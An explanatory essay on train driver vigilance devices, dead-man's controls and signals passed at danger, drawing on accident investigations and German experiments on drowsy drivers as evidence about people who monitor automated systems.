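# Train driver vigilance devices and signals passed at danger as evidence about people who monitor automation

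## What a train driver has to attend to, and why railways check on it

A vigilance device in a train's cab requires the driver to respond at intervals and brakes the train if the driver doesn't. North American railways call it an alerter, and German railways call it the Sifa. The dead-man's control, which is older and simpler, brakes the train if the driver releases a handle or pedal. Railways have used such equipment for more than a century, but they have still investigated accidents in which a driver who was awake and responded to the equipment as the rules required ran past a stop signal.

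This history is relevant to other industries that now employ automation monitors, people whose job is to watch an automated system and intervene when it fails. One example is the safety driver, who sits in an automated road vehicle while a company tests it. An employer has to find out whether the safety driver is ready to act, and railways have tried several ways of checking this in train drivers.

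### Steering, route and speed

A train driver controls the train's speed, deciding when to start, how fast to run, when to brake and where to stop. The rails steer the train, and a signaller sets the points that determine which track it takes. The driver cannot change the route from the cab.

McLeod, Walker and colleagues, in *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, call the driver's situation paradoxical. The view from the front of a fast train is full of strong visual motion, which people use without conscious thought to guide themselves when they walk, run or drive a car. But except in a few situations, such as creeping up to the buffers at the end of a platform, this motion gives a train driver no information that the task needs. The driver has to work out the right speed from signs, signals and memory.

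Railways call this memory route knowledge, and it includes where the signals stand and where the speed limits begin. It lets the driver prepare for things before they come into view, and it also produces expectations. For example, McLeod and colleagues mention that a driver may remember that the next signal has shown caution on every approach for the past fortnight, or that the last six caution signals all cleared before the train reached them because a queue of trains was moving ahead. Such expectations are usually right, and nobody could drive a train well without them. When they are wrong, the driver may carry out a plan that doesn't suit the conditions that day. After a train took a junction too fast, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents on British railways, included advice in *Overspeed at Cambridge Junction, Hertfordshire, 11 December 2025* (2026)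 that drivers should not infer the route ahead from the routes that signallers commonly set.

### From clear to stop

Signals along the line give the driver information about track that is still out of sight. In the simplest arrangement, green means clear, yellow means caution (prepare to stop at a later signal), and red means stop.

The need for that advance notice follows from the distance a train takes to stop. At a steady rate of braking the distance is

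d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed at which braking begins and a is the deceleration. Suppose that a passenger train is running at 100 mph, or 44.7 metres per second, and that its driver brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared. The train needs about 1,665 metres, slightly more than a mile, and comes to rest after about 75 seconds. Because the speed enters as a square, the same train at 50 mph needs only a quarter of the distance.

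A driver passes a green signal at 100 mph, and the next signal is yellow. The red signal is a mile further on, perhaps round a bend, so the driver has to start braking at once, before the red is visible. If the driver misses the yellow and reacts only when the red comes into view 400 metres away, ordinary braking will slow the train only to about 87 mph by the time it passes the red. Braking twice as hard will slow it to about 72 mph. To stop in time with ordinary braking, the driver needed to start more than a kilometre earlier.

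Railway signals have to serve trains that brake very differently. The Independent Transport Safety Regulator (2011), then the rail safety regulator of New South Wales, described how the state's railways add an indication called medium before the caution signal. A heavily loaded freight train may need over a kilometre to stop, so its driver starts braking at the medium signal, while the driver of a light commuter train can wait until the caution signal is closer. The right braking point also depends on the gradient, the train and how well the wheels grip the rails that day, so drivers need long training. Even a driver who has seen every signal correctly can brake too late.

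### Signals passed at danger

A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without authority. A signaller may sometimes instruct a driver to pass a red signal, and doing so is not a SPAD. RAIB is investigating a derailment that followed such an instruction. A failed machine was blocking the only signalled route out of a platform, so the signaller had to send a train past the red signal and along the line in the wrong direction.

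Some SPADs have little to do with the driver. A fault may turn a signal red when a train is already too close to stop, or an unattended vehicle may roll past a red signal. The Independent Transport Safety Regulator put these in separate classes. In the most frequent class, which also has more potential for a serious collision or derailment, the driver misread a signal or misjudged the braking, or the brakes performed worse than they should have.

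Britain's main line has about 300 signals passed at danger (SPADs) a year. RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, counted 306 in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before, although its measure of SPAD risk was 52% of the 2006 level. Few SPADs hurt anyone. A stop signal normally stays red until the train in front has also cleared a stretch of track beyond the signal, called the overlap, so a driver who slides a short way past the signal is still on empty track. A signaller who notices in time can radio the crew. Many trains also have train protection, equipment that brakes a train because of its position or speed relative to a signal or limit, regardless of what the driver has acknowledged.

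All of this can fail to prevent a collision if the train is fast and the line ahead is occupied. On 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London ran into the back of another near Elstow, in Bedfordshire, which had stopped unexpectedly after its brakes applied automatically. The stopped train's presence would have made the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting signals and routes, turn the signal behind it to red (Railnews, 2026). The Corby train passed two yellow signals and then that red one (Gordons LLP, *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains*, 2026). RAIB later found that it passed the red signal at about 58 mph and was still accelerating (reproduced in Black Cat Radio, *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*). It had reached about 76 mph when the driver first braked, around ten seconds before the impact, and it hit the other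 train at around 50 mph. The driver died, and more than 160 people were injured.

Those figures imply that the train decelerated at roughly 1.2 metres per second squared, double the rate in the example above. They also imply that it covered about 280 metres under braking and would have needed nearly 500 to stop. By the time the driver braked, no response could have prevented the collision. RAIB has not yet established why the train passed the red signal, so Elstow is evidence about distance and speed but not, so far, about the driver's state of mind.

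### The driver alone in the cab

A steam locomotive carried at least two people, because someone had to feed the fire while the driver drove. The fireman could also look out for signals, and would notice if the driver collapsed. Electric and diesel trains have no fire to feed, and once railways began to run them with one person in the cab, nobody else was there to notice if the driver fainted. The train's movement gave little sign of it either, because a train with an unconscious driver stays on its rails and runs on at speed past one signal after another, whereas a car would soon leave its lane. Railways therefore needed a machine to detect whether the driver was conscious.

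Conditions less extreme than fainting are much more common and harder to detect, and the work itself can cause some of them. In *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*, written for Canada's transport ministry, Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021) found that too little work leads to boredom, fatigue, overconfidence and complacency, and that too much leads to confusion and exhaustion.

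Since 2021 British train operators have entered the causes of SPADs in a national database. Monk's *Silent strain, visible risk* reports that 29% of 689 recorded events had at least one cause related to fatigue, health or wellbeing, making this the second most common of the database's ten categories for job and organisational causes. If the records are complete, even a perfect detector of tired or unwell drivers would have had nothing to detect in about 70% of the events. The records may well be incomplete, since Monk found several cases in which the person had not told managers about a mental or emotional difficulty before the SPAD. Mental and emotional troubles make up almost three quarters of the category's health entries, and a pedal would not detect many of these, because a driver who is grieving, for example, can still hold it down.

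### Five things a check might establish

People who say that a driver was "alert" or "in control" may mean any of five conditions. Most arguments about cab devices go wrong by confusing them, so each needs its own name.

- *Presence*: the driver is at the controls.
- *Responsiveness*: the driver is able to notice a prompt and make the movement that it calls for.
- *Acknowledgement*: the driver has made the required response to a particular warning.
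- *Attention*: the driver is taking in the line and its signals, and what they mean for this train.
- *Correct action*: the driver does what the situation requires, in time.

The driver running at 100 mph towards a yellow signal, with a red one a mile beyond it, must keep a pedal in the cab pressed down. The cab also has the British Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a warning before restrictive signals and brakes the train unless the driver acknowledges the warning by pressing a button.

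A driver can be present but unable to respond, for example when asleep with the weight of a leg holding the pedal down. A driver who is awake and able to respond may still fail to acknowledge a warning because of a radio call, and the train then brakes. A driver may also press the button promptly, as on thousands of earlier occasions, while thinking about something else, and a moment later be unable to say what colour the signal was. That driver has acknowledged the warning without attending to the signal. Finally, a driver may attend to a yellow signal and know exactly what it means, but wrongly hold the speed too long, expecting the red to clear because it cleared on the last six runs.

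The last two cases have both happened in Britain. McLeod and colleagues cite the collisions at Purley in 1989 and Watford Junction in 1996, in each of which a driver acknowledged two warnings but failed to brake in time. A driver can also start out responding correctly and then stop. RAIB's *Overspeeding at Grantham South Junction, 26 September 2025* describes a driver who passed a yellow signal with an indicator for the diverging route and at first kept the train below 30 mph, as the route required, so a check just after the signal would have found nothing wrong. After around 350 metres the driver began to apply power, and the train lurched through the junction fast enough to throw standing passengers to the floor.

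A driver can meet one of the five conditions without meeting all those before it. A practised driver may brake at the right place out of habit, with little attention to the signal. Tests that rely on outcomes can therefore miss a good deal of inattention, even over a long run of correct stops. A dead-man's control checks for presence, a timed vigilance device for responsiveness, and AWS for acknowledgement. None of them measures attention, and neither does train protection, which is designed to act on the train.

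### Vigilance and selective attention

Attention has at least two meanings in this field, which McLeod and colleagues separate for train drivers. One is vigilance, the sustained readiness to detect rare events during long uneventful periods. Psychologists have studied it in watch-keeping tasks, where an observer waits for infrequent signals and detection tends to decline as the watch goes on. An occasional message that the observer has to answer can often prevent this decline, while frequent signals that need no response may make it worse.

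That finding only partly justifies the vigilance device, because the answer might be a report of what the next signal shows or a button push that is the same whatever the signal shows. A driver can push the button without looking out of the window, so the device does not measure vigilance.

Selective attention is about where a person's attention is at a given moment. People mostly look at one thing at a time, and a driver has to look at the speedometer, the timetable and the track as well as the signals. In an eye-movement study by Merat and colleagues, reported by McLeod and colleagues, drivers' attention was elsewhere for a significant proportion of signals until the AWS warning drew it. This contradicted witnesses at the inquiry into the collision at Southall, in west London, who maintained that drivers would always be looking at a signal before the warning sounded. The result does not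 imply that the drivers were drowsy.

The two failures need different remedies. A prompt at any time during a dull hour may help a driver whose vigilance is fading, but an alert driver who is looking at the wrong thing needs the prompt at the right place on the line. A badly timed prompt could draw that driver's eyes away from the signal.

Most train drivers set power and brakes by hand rather than monitor automation, though on some lines the system starts, drives and stops the train while a driver in the cab watches. Like automation monitors, manual drivers go through long stretches in which nothing unusual happens, with an occasional event that they must not miss. According to the Independent Transport Safety Regulator, drivers pass many tens of thousands of signals a year uneventfully. But manual drivers must control their speed even on a quiet run, and a driver who neglects this will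 sooner or later run late or miss a station. An automation monitor who stops watching may see no consequence until the system fails.

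## Dead-man's controls and timed vigilance devices

In one common form of dead-man's control, the driver turns a horizontal handle to set the power while holding it down against a spring. The handle presses a rod onto a switch inside the controller. If the driver lets go, the spring lifts the handle and the switch opens, which cuts the power and applies the brakes. Other trains have a button under the driver's palm, a grip the driver keeps twisted, or a pedal.

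Operators of electric trams and urban railways adopted dead-man's controls early in the twentieth century, as they moved to having only one person at the front. The Birney car, a small American tram built for a crew of one, brought the controls into wide use. The 1918 Malbone Street train crash in Brooklyn strengthened the case for them on New York's trains, although the driver had not collapsed. Main-line railways needed them less while they kept two people in the cab, which many did for decades after they stopped using steam.

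Few rescues by dead-man's controls are documented. A Manhattan borough historian has counted at least three on the New York subway, in 1927, 1940 and 2010. Drivers seldom collapse at the controls, so the list would be short even if the device worked every time. Because collapses are rare, railways have also had few real tests of the device's main assumption, that a driver who loses consciousness will let go.

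### Why the pedal held at Waterfall

That assumption very probably failed in New South Wales on 31 January 2003. A four-car train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers and two crew and accelerated downhill under full power. About 2 km later it overturned at roughly 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver soon after the train left the station.

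The train, a Tangara, had two dead-man's controls, and the driver could use either. One was a twist grip on the power handle. The other was a pedal that the driver had to hold in a middle position, because pressing too lightly or too hard would apply the brakes. Investigators tested the equipment after the accident and found it worked correctly.

They then measured the forces on that pedal and on five others. Setting a pedal took between 84 and 96 newtons, about the weight of 9 kg. It then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg. Nobody had specified a minimum for this release force.

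The driver weighed about 118 kg. Three police volunteers of his height and weight played an incapacitated driver in a simulator. When they put both feet on the pedal and pushed them forward to the wall of the foot well, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in the middle position. One foot was enough with the legs crossed and the seat set back. Wedging a knee under the desk, or a shoe under the foot heater, also held the pedal. The investigators repeated some of these trials in the non-driving cab of a moving train and got the same results. A limp hand could also keep the twist grip turned, but the testers could not reproduce this reliably. The trials show that an unconscious man of that build could hold the pedal, but not where the driver's feet were.

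State Rail, the operator, had known of the weakness for fourteen years. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote to the manager of the Tangara project that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then said in March 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters, risk assessments and proposals for adding a vigilance device followed over the next twelve years. The only change the investigators could find was to the direction in which the grip twisted, and State Rail had made it to protect drivers' health.

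Some drivers deliberately defeated the pedal. Investigators heard that these drivers wedged the stick of a red flag between the desk and the pedal. The investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one, although maintenance staff may have made some. The switch under a pedal responds to any suitable force, whether it comes from an attentive driver, an unconscious one or a stick, so a held pedal doesn't prove that a driver is alert or even present.

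### From holding to releasing

Timed vigilance devices require the driver to release a control and press it again at intervals, so a weight left on the pedal cannot defeat them. In the usual German Sifa, the driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least once every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the brakes apply at 35 seconds. Releasing the pedal and pressing it again at any moment before the brakes apply restarts the count from zero.

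Drivers can release the pedal before the lamp lights. This spares them many alarms, but it also weakens the device as a test of responsiveness. A driver who has settled into lifting a foot every twenty seconds or so never sees the lamp, and so shows only that they are still making the movement, not that they would notice a prompt.

The French device, known by its initials as VACMA, was introduced to stop drivers from cheating an earlier control. Foot and Doniol-Shaw (2008), in *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams*, trace it to the national railway, SNCF, whose drivers had to grip a hoop underneath the wheel that controlled the power. Drivers could hold the hoop in place with a strap instead, which left them free to move about the cab on non-stop runs of several hours. In 1965 SNCF's engineers introduced a control that drivers also had to release at intervals,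 which could not be done with a strap. The engineers specified an action that drivers could perform unconsciously, so that constantly repeating it would not become a burden.

Measuring alertness was a later justification for VACMA, not the engineers' original one. Foot and Doniol-Shaw suggest that managers found it easier to defend to drivers than a suspicion of cheating. The alertness justification fits badly with the specification, because an action that drivers can perform without thinking is poor evidence of alertness. On 30 August 2004, a tram in Rouen hit another standing at a station. Investigators concluded that the driver of the moving tram had very probably become drowsy. He had operated the VACMA at least twice without seeing the tram ahead. French researchers had reported in 1991 that people can keep up a repeated movement while their vigilance falls.

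VACMA also limits how long the driver may let go. On most French trams, the driver can hold the button for up to 12 seconds or release it for up to 2. Beyond either limit a buzzer sounds, and the emergency brake applies 2 seconds later unless the driver responds. The release limit serves the same purpose as the old dead-man's control, and the holding limit means that strapping the button down no longer works. Metro trains allow 30 seconds of holding and 2 of release, and main-line trains allow 55 and 5. Strasbourg's trams allow 8 seconds of either. An alarm then sounds, a faster one follows 2 seconds later, and the tram brakes 2 seconds after that.

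British trains commonly have a pedal and an alarm that sounds about once a minute, when the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. Vigilance devices in New South Wales typically wait, show a light and then make a sound before applying the brakes. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, only versions that take account of the train's speed and the driver's other actions could complete this cycle in under a minute.

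The Tangara trains had no vigilance device, so the Waterfall inquiry examined whether one would have helped. The driver's last probable action was to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed the signal where the investigators' timing ends. A study for the inquiry concluded that the type of device on the state's double-deck intercity trains would have slowed the train below its overturning speed, though the margin cannot have been wide. The Ministry also warned that on a different stretch of line a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the device's shortest cycle, so a vigilance device could not completely replace or back up a dead-man's control.

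### How far the train runs before the brakes apply

The worst case for a timed device is a driver who responds and then immediately loses consciousness. The train runs on for the whole of the interval and the whole of the warning, so the longest distance between the last response and the brake command is

D = v × (T + W)

where v is the speed, T is the longest interval allowed before a warning, and W is the time from the start of the warning to the brake command. For Sifa, T is 30 seconds and W is 5. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, the train covers about 1.6 km. A device with an interval of 60 seconds and a warning of 5 lets a train at 125 mph run about 3.6 km. If the driver always waits for the warning before responding, and is equally likely to collapse at any point in the interval, the average distance is v × (T/2 + W), which for Sifa at 160 km/h comes to about 900 metres.

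These figures do not include braking. The driver in the earlier example passed a yellow signal at 100 mph with a red one a mile beyond it. Suppose the driver resets a Sifa at the yellow signal and then faints. The brakes apply 35 seconds later, when the train is about 45 metres short of the red signal. At the ordinary rate of braking in that example, the train stops about a mile past the red. Emergency braking would shorten this distance, but not nearly enough to stop the train before the signal.

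With a fixed interval, the distance grows in proportion to speed. The Swiss equivalent of Sifa measures the interval in distance instead, and some German devices take account of both distance and time. American freight alerters come close to the Swiss principle through a formula. The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. That gives 60 seconds at 40 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in either case, because speed cancels out:

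v × T = V × (2,400 / V) / 3,600 = 2/3 mile

V is the speed in miles per hour, and dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Below 20 mph the formula would give very long intervals, so the rule requires an interval between 110 and 130 seconds. The rule also allows a tolerance of 10 seconds either way, which at 60 mph could increase the distance travelled in one interval from two-thirds of a mile to five-sixths.

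The warning time does not get shorter as speed increases. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) describes the warning on one Union Pacific locomotive as 10 seconds of lights, followed by 10 seconds of lights and an increasingly intense sound. With that warning, a train at 60 mph could run a mile before the brakes applied.

| Device | Interval before warning | Warning | Speed | Longest run to the brake command |
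|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Sifa | 30 s | 5 s | 160 km/h | 1.6 km |
| One-minute device | 60 s | 5 s | 125 mph (201 km/h) | 3.6 km |
| American alerter with a 20-second warning | 53 s | 20 s | 45 mph (72 km/h) | 1.5 km |
| Usual French tram | 12 s | 2 s | 50 km/h | 190 m |
| Strasbourg tram | 8 s | 4 s | 50 km/h | 170 m |

Shortening the interval reduces the distance but gives the driver more to do. A driver who responds once every T seconds makes 3,600/T responses an hour, which is 120 for Sifa and 300 for the usual French tram. The returns diminish quickly. At 160 km/h, cutting the interval from 60 seconds to 30 reduces the distance by 1.3 km and adds 60 responses an hour, while cutting it from 10 seconds to 5 reduces the distance by only 220 metres and adds 360. A shorter warning also reduces the distance, but it gives a driver who is merely busy less time to prevent an unnecessary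 emergency stop, which can throw standing passengers off their feet.

A short interval burdens the driver, and the more often a driver repeats a movement, the less thought it is likely to need. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, has nevertheless argued that repetition can help. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012), the rule that extended alerters to freight locomotives generally, summarises the Board's reasoning about two collisions.

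At Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, an engineer (the American term for a train driver) failed to stop at a signal. He was probably distracted or in a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting seconds. The Board concluded that he could have cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep. At Anding, Mississippi, in 2005, a train without an alerter ran past a stop signal, and the collision killed all four crew members on the two trains. The train had passed its caution signal four minutes earlier, long enough for an alerter to go off four or five times. The Board thought the engineer probably could not have reset an alerter that often by reflex without becoming more aware.

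That is a judgement about one night, not an experimental result, and the driver at Rouen responded at least twice without seeing the tram ahead. But it identifies a benefit that the exposure formula leaves out. Several prompts between a caution signal and a stop signal give a drowsy driver several chances to wake up, and if the driver misses one, the brakes apply.

The regulator expected only modest gains from the rule, partly because most freight locomotives already had alerters. It estimated that the alerter requirements would cost about $4.5 million over twenty years and save about $2.3 million by preventing accidents, both in discounted terms.

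### How French tramways adopted the device

Foot and Doniol-Shaw asked French rail experts to explain VACMA's intervals but got no convincing answer. Some pointed to the weight of the vehicles, their braking distances and the gaps between them, which might explain why trams have the shortest times. But a tram driver can let go for 4 seconds before the brakes apply, and in a city that is long enough to run a red light and cross a junction. In the United States, the *Automated monitoring* section of the Code of Federal Regulations lets each passenger railroad choose the timing, but requires it to consider train speed and the signal system and to document the basis for its choice.

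The French study grew out of an assessment of the Translohr, a tram on rubber tyres that follows a central rail. Clermont-Ferrand had chosen it for a new line, and a committee representing the transport operator's staff requested an independent evaluation of the cab. The manufacturer had first intended the vehicle to run as a bus as well, and that version needed no dead-man's control. When the plan changed, the manufacturer assembled one from parts already certified on other vehicles. The push buttons resembled those on SNCF trains. The timing came from Alstom's Citadis tram, where a buzzer sounded after the driver had held the control for 13 seconds and the brake came on 2 seconds later.

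The Translohr's driver controlled power and braking with pedals and had to work the buttons by hand. Each part had been used before, but Foot and Doniol-Shaw found no precedent for the combination in more than a hundred years of electric trams. The designers had not treated it as an innovation. French regulation made this easy to overlook because it required a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, and copying the existing system's certified components was a convenient way to meet that test.

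A copied control design had already injured tram drivers in Paris. The standard French tram had a power handle with a built-in dead-man's control, modelled on one from the Lyon metro. Drivers in Lyon hardly needed the handle because the metro had an automatic pilot, but the tram drivers had to hold it while they drove, and they developed disorders of the hands, wrists, arms and shoulders. Their complaints led to a redesign, but nobody recorded the reasons for it outside the discussions between the operator and the manufacturer. Bordeaux later opened a tramway with a type of handle that drivers in Paris had rejected.

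None of the operators in the study could remember a dead-man's control ever contributing to safety, and a national database of tram accidents, set up in 2004, contained no such case. The devices may still have been useful, but without such cases the operators could not learn from accidents whether 8 seconds worked better than 12, or a pedal better than a button, though they could observe the effect on drivers' arms every day.

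Foot and Doniol-Shaw prefer the arrangement in Saint-Étienne, which has used pedals since 1959. The driver keeps the left foot halfway down on a pedal, and the tram brakes at once, without a buzzer, if the foot presses harder or lifts. Drivers had no complaints about it. Foot and Doniol-Shaw suggest that steady pressure becomes a background task, whereas pressing in a rhythm with one foot would interfere with controlling power and brakes with the other. They also hypothesize that a startled driver may move the left foot and so brake the tram sooner.

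Their preference rests partly on the medical assumption that a person who collapses lets go. Waterfall is strong evidence against relying on it. The Tangara pedal also had a middle position, and a collapsed driver's legs could hold it there. A different spring or a better-placed pedal might reduce that risk, but an operator would have to test it with people of different builds, as the Waterfall investigators did. Their argument about cheating is more persuasive. Tram stops are a couple of minutes apart and a supervisor can enter the cab at any of them, so a tram driver has little to gain from defeating a pedal and a fair chance of being caught. On a long freight run, stops are far apart and supervisors have few chances to enter the cab.

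### What counts as a response

A vigilance device restarts its timer when the driver responds, and its designers have to choose which actions count as a response. The forms of Sifa and VACMA described above require the driver to release a particular pedal or button. American alerters have a reset button, but ordinary driving also restarts the timer. The federal rule lists six controls whose movement can do this: the throttle, the dynamic brake handle, the horn, the bell, the automatic brake valve, and the valve that releases the locomotive's own brakes. At least three of the six must work as resets at any time.

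Because moving the throttle restarts the timer, the engineer doesn't have to press a button while busy with the train, and most of the alarms come during quiet stretches. A throttle movement is probably better evidence of engagement than a push on a button that does nothing else. But the timer restarts even when the movement is wrong, such as opening the throttle on the approach to a red signal.

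The arrangement also depends on a person having made the movement, which was not always the case on 40 of Union Pacific's locomotives. These had a horn sequencer, which sounds the two long blasts, one short and one long that American trains must give at road crossings. One push on a foot pedal starts the sequence, which repeats until a second push stops it. The wiring restarted the alerter's timer at every blast, so a single push could keep the alarm from sounding for as long as the horn went on.

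Investigators discovered this after a collision at Hoxie, Arkansas. At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a caution signal and then a stop signal, and ran head-on into a northbound train where two tracks narrowed to one. The southbound train's engineer and conductor died, and the two crew members of the other train were seriously hurt. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), the engineer started the horn sequencer nearly five minutes before the impact, and the horn sounded for just over four minutes. The engineer moved the throttle once in that time, but took no action after the caution signal until the horn stopped.

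In February 2015, while the investigation was still open, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations after finding that automated events were resetting alerters as if a person had acted. Safety+Health's *NTSB issues rail recommendations to help prevent reset of 'alerters'* reports that the Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to revise its regulations as needed to prohibit such resets. The regulator answered in November that its rule already prohibited them, because it required the engineer to move the horn handle, and the sequencer sounded every blast after the first automatically. But the rule would not cover freight locomotives as old as these until 2017. Union Pacific modified all 40, and the regulator advised other railroads to check theirs.

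The NTSB's final report, *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, attributes the accident to the crew having fallen asleep. The engineer's sleep apnoea was inadequately treated, and the conductor had an irregular work schedule. The report lists the horn sequencer as a contributing cause because the sequencer had "negated the operation" of the alerter. The Federal Railroad Administration, writing before the Board had settled on a cause, identified two intervals during the horn's sounding in which the alerter could have given an alarm and then braked the train. It could not determine whether this would have prevented the collision, or rule out that the engineer had been resetting the alerter by hand.

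Somebody in the cab switched the horn off 44 seconds before the impact. At 45 mph the alerter needed 53 seconds without a response before its first alarm, so after that it could not have sounded before the impact even if it had worked as intended. *NTSB: Crew fatigue main reason behind fatal 2014 train crash*, by the broadcaster KSL, reports that the Board's medical officer, Mary Pat McKay, compared the action to hitting the snooze button on an alarm clock, which people can do without being awake.

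If she was right, the case against the sequencer is a little weaker. The horn had not kept the crew awake, and an alarm in the cab might not have woken them either. With correct wiring, the alerter would still have braked the train if they slept through the alarm, unless one of them silenced it by the same kind of reflex.

The NTSB had been concerned about reflex resets long before Hoxie. In 1997 the Federal Railroad Administration told the NTSB that it had begun research on a modification to stop engineers from resetting alerters while dozing, and had approved money for a prototype. After another collision that year, at Delia, Kansas, the NTSB recommended alerters that engineers could not reset by reflex. The Federal Railroad Administration said in 2012 that its new rule addressed this recommendation along with the NTSB's others. Yet the rule requires every alerter to have a manual reset,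 and the engineer at Sugar Valley could have cancelled his alerter in his sleep.

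## Responding correctly while drowsy: the experiments on automatic responding

The engineer at Sugar Valley may not have been unusual. *A Holistic Approach to Operator Alertness Research* (Freund, Knipling and colleagues, 1995) reports that drowsy engineers could reset the alerter unconsciously, and that this had prompted a call to redesign part of the controls. The Federal Railroad Administration had agreed to fund a prototype, but the contractor then withdrew. The NTSB recorded that the firm expected systems that keep trains apart automatically to leave no market for a better alerter.

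Researchers at the University of Marburg had by then spent years studying how drowsy people operate a German Sifa. The German Federal Railway regarded correct operation of the device as a guarantee that the driver was alert and ready for whatever the run required. This assumes that a driver who releases the pedal in time is awake, and that a driver who is awake is watching the line. Freund and colleagues rejected the second assumption because a driver's mind can wander while awake. The Marburg group mainly tested the first.

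Even before running any experiments, researchers doubted that responding to the Sifa, the German train driver vigilance device, showed that a driver was vigilant. Laboratory tests of vigilance use faint signals at unpredictable times, whereas the Sifa prompts drivers at fixed times and has a loud horn. Drivers might therefore keep responding to it long after they could no longer detect subtle signals.

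### Second nature within months

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977) describes the programme while it was still under way. The researchers were recording how drivers worked the device on an electric locomotive, comparing trained and untrained people on a laboratory simulator, and studying people who operated the device while driving a car on monotonous roads. They reported that train drivers developed their own rhythm, which let them operate the device correctly even when their vigilance was low.

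*The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) gives a fuller account, based on open conversations with about 50 drivers. The interviewers questioned drivers less if they seemed to treat the subject as a professional taboo. The drivers ranked shift work as the greatest strain of the job, closely followed by monotony. All found it especially tiring to drive long-distance freight or sleeper trains through the night at a constant high speed. They said deep sleep was rare but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers whose eyes had closed, whose heads had dropped or who were snoring, yet who still released the pedal a few times unprompted before the horn first sounded.

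Every driver said that they were operating the Sifa "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it was second nature after several months.

The researchers also observed drivers at work and logged their use of the device over normal shifts. Most drivers released the pedal at fairly steady intervals, even while concentrating on the train. The interval differed from one driver to the next but was usually between 10 and 20 seconds. A driver who releases the pedal every 15 seconds does so 240 times an hour, twice as often as the Sifa requires. Older drivers complained of back and leg pain after long trips, and some blamed their varicose veins on the pedal.

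In 1972 a government commission had surveyed a very large sample of German drivers and found that horn warnings were infrequent and forced brakings extremely rare. Peter and colleagues thought this was hard to reconcile with the interviews, because if drowsiness is common and the device detects it, the brakes should come on fairly often. The drivers said that most emergency brakings happened at low speed or during shunting, when other tasks made it harder to attend to the pedal.

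The interviews were unstandardised, and drivers who disliked the pedal had a reason to criticise it but also to hide that they dozed at the controls. The researchers needed to measure drowsiness and pedal use at the same time to resolve this uncertainty.

### The silent chamber

A useful experiment had to make people drowsy but not so sleepy that they stopped pressing. After trying several arrangements on volunteers, themselves and some professional drivers, Peter and colleagues settled on a 160-minute session in a dark, silent chamber. A much shorter session did not make people drowsy enough, and a much longer one would have strained many of them needlessly.

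Subjects operated a real Sifa pedal connected to a simulator of the timing cycle, with a real horn that sounded at 85 decibels. They first watched recordings of uneventful scenes and had to tell them apart. Their answers didn't matter, but the task brought everyone to a similar level of concentration and began to wear down their vigilance while they got used to the pedal. After that, the pedal was their only task, and they kept their eyes closed, which the researchers checked by recording eye movements.

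The researchers left out a driving task because they thought any laboratory version would be unconvincing. They also would not have known whether a subject was treating the driving or the pedal as the main job.

The experimenters measured alertness with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. These rhythms slow as a person falls asleep. Someone who is awake and relaxed with closed eyes produces strong alpha waves, at 8 to 13 cycles a second. As the person drifts off, alpha waves fade and slower theta waves, at 3 to 7 cycles a second, replace them. Short bursts of activity called sleep spindles then mark light sleep. Faster beta waves, above 14 cycles a second, often appear when something rouses the sleeper.

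### What happened around each release

Peter and colleagues published sample recordings in which one subject's EEG contained long stretches of slow activity. They interpreted this as deep drowsiness passing into light sleep. The subject still released the pedal at fairly regular intervals of well under 20 seconds and received no warnings.

The EEG around individual releases contradicts the idea that the subject was working the pedal while asleep. In one example, the subject was in light sleep, with clear spindles, when the cycle ran out. The sleep pattern continued while the lamp was lit for 2.5 seconds, as expected with closed eyes, and for a moment after the horn began. Then beta waves appeared and grew, alpha waves followed, and the subject released the pedal.

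After a period of light sleep, the same person also released the pedal without a lamp or horn as a prompt. The EEG went through the same sequence, and the change began shortly before the foot moved. Alpha activity peaked several seconds after the release and then declined again. Peter and colleagues concluded that their subjects woke briefly to release the pedal, and did not operate it in light sleep or the deepest drowsiness. The subjects often sank back within seconds.

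The researchers proposed conditioning as the explanation. The horn and the threat of an emergency stop are both unpleasant, so a person who experiences them often enough learns to rouse just in time to avoid them, and the arousals come to follow the device's cycle. The recordings fit this explanation but don't prove it. A stronger test would change the length of the cycle and see whether the timing of the arousals changed with it.

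An automatic response in this sense is a learned awakening that lasts just long enough for one movement. The Sifa record looks excellent because the person makes every release on time and is more or less awake at that instant. The record doesn't cover the seconds between releases, when Peter and colleagues thought the person was extremely unlikely to react adequately to anything unexpected.

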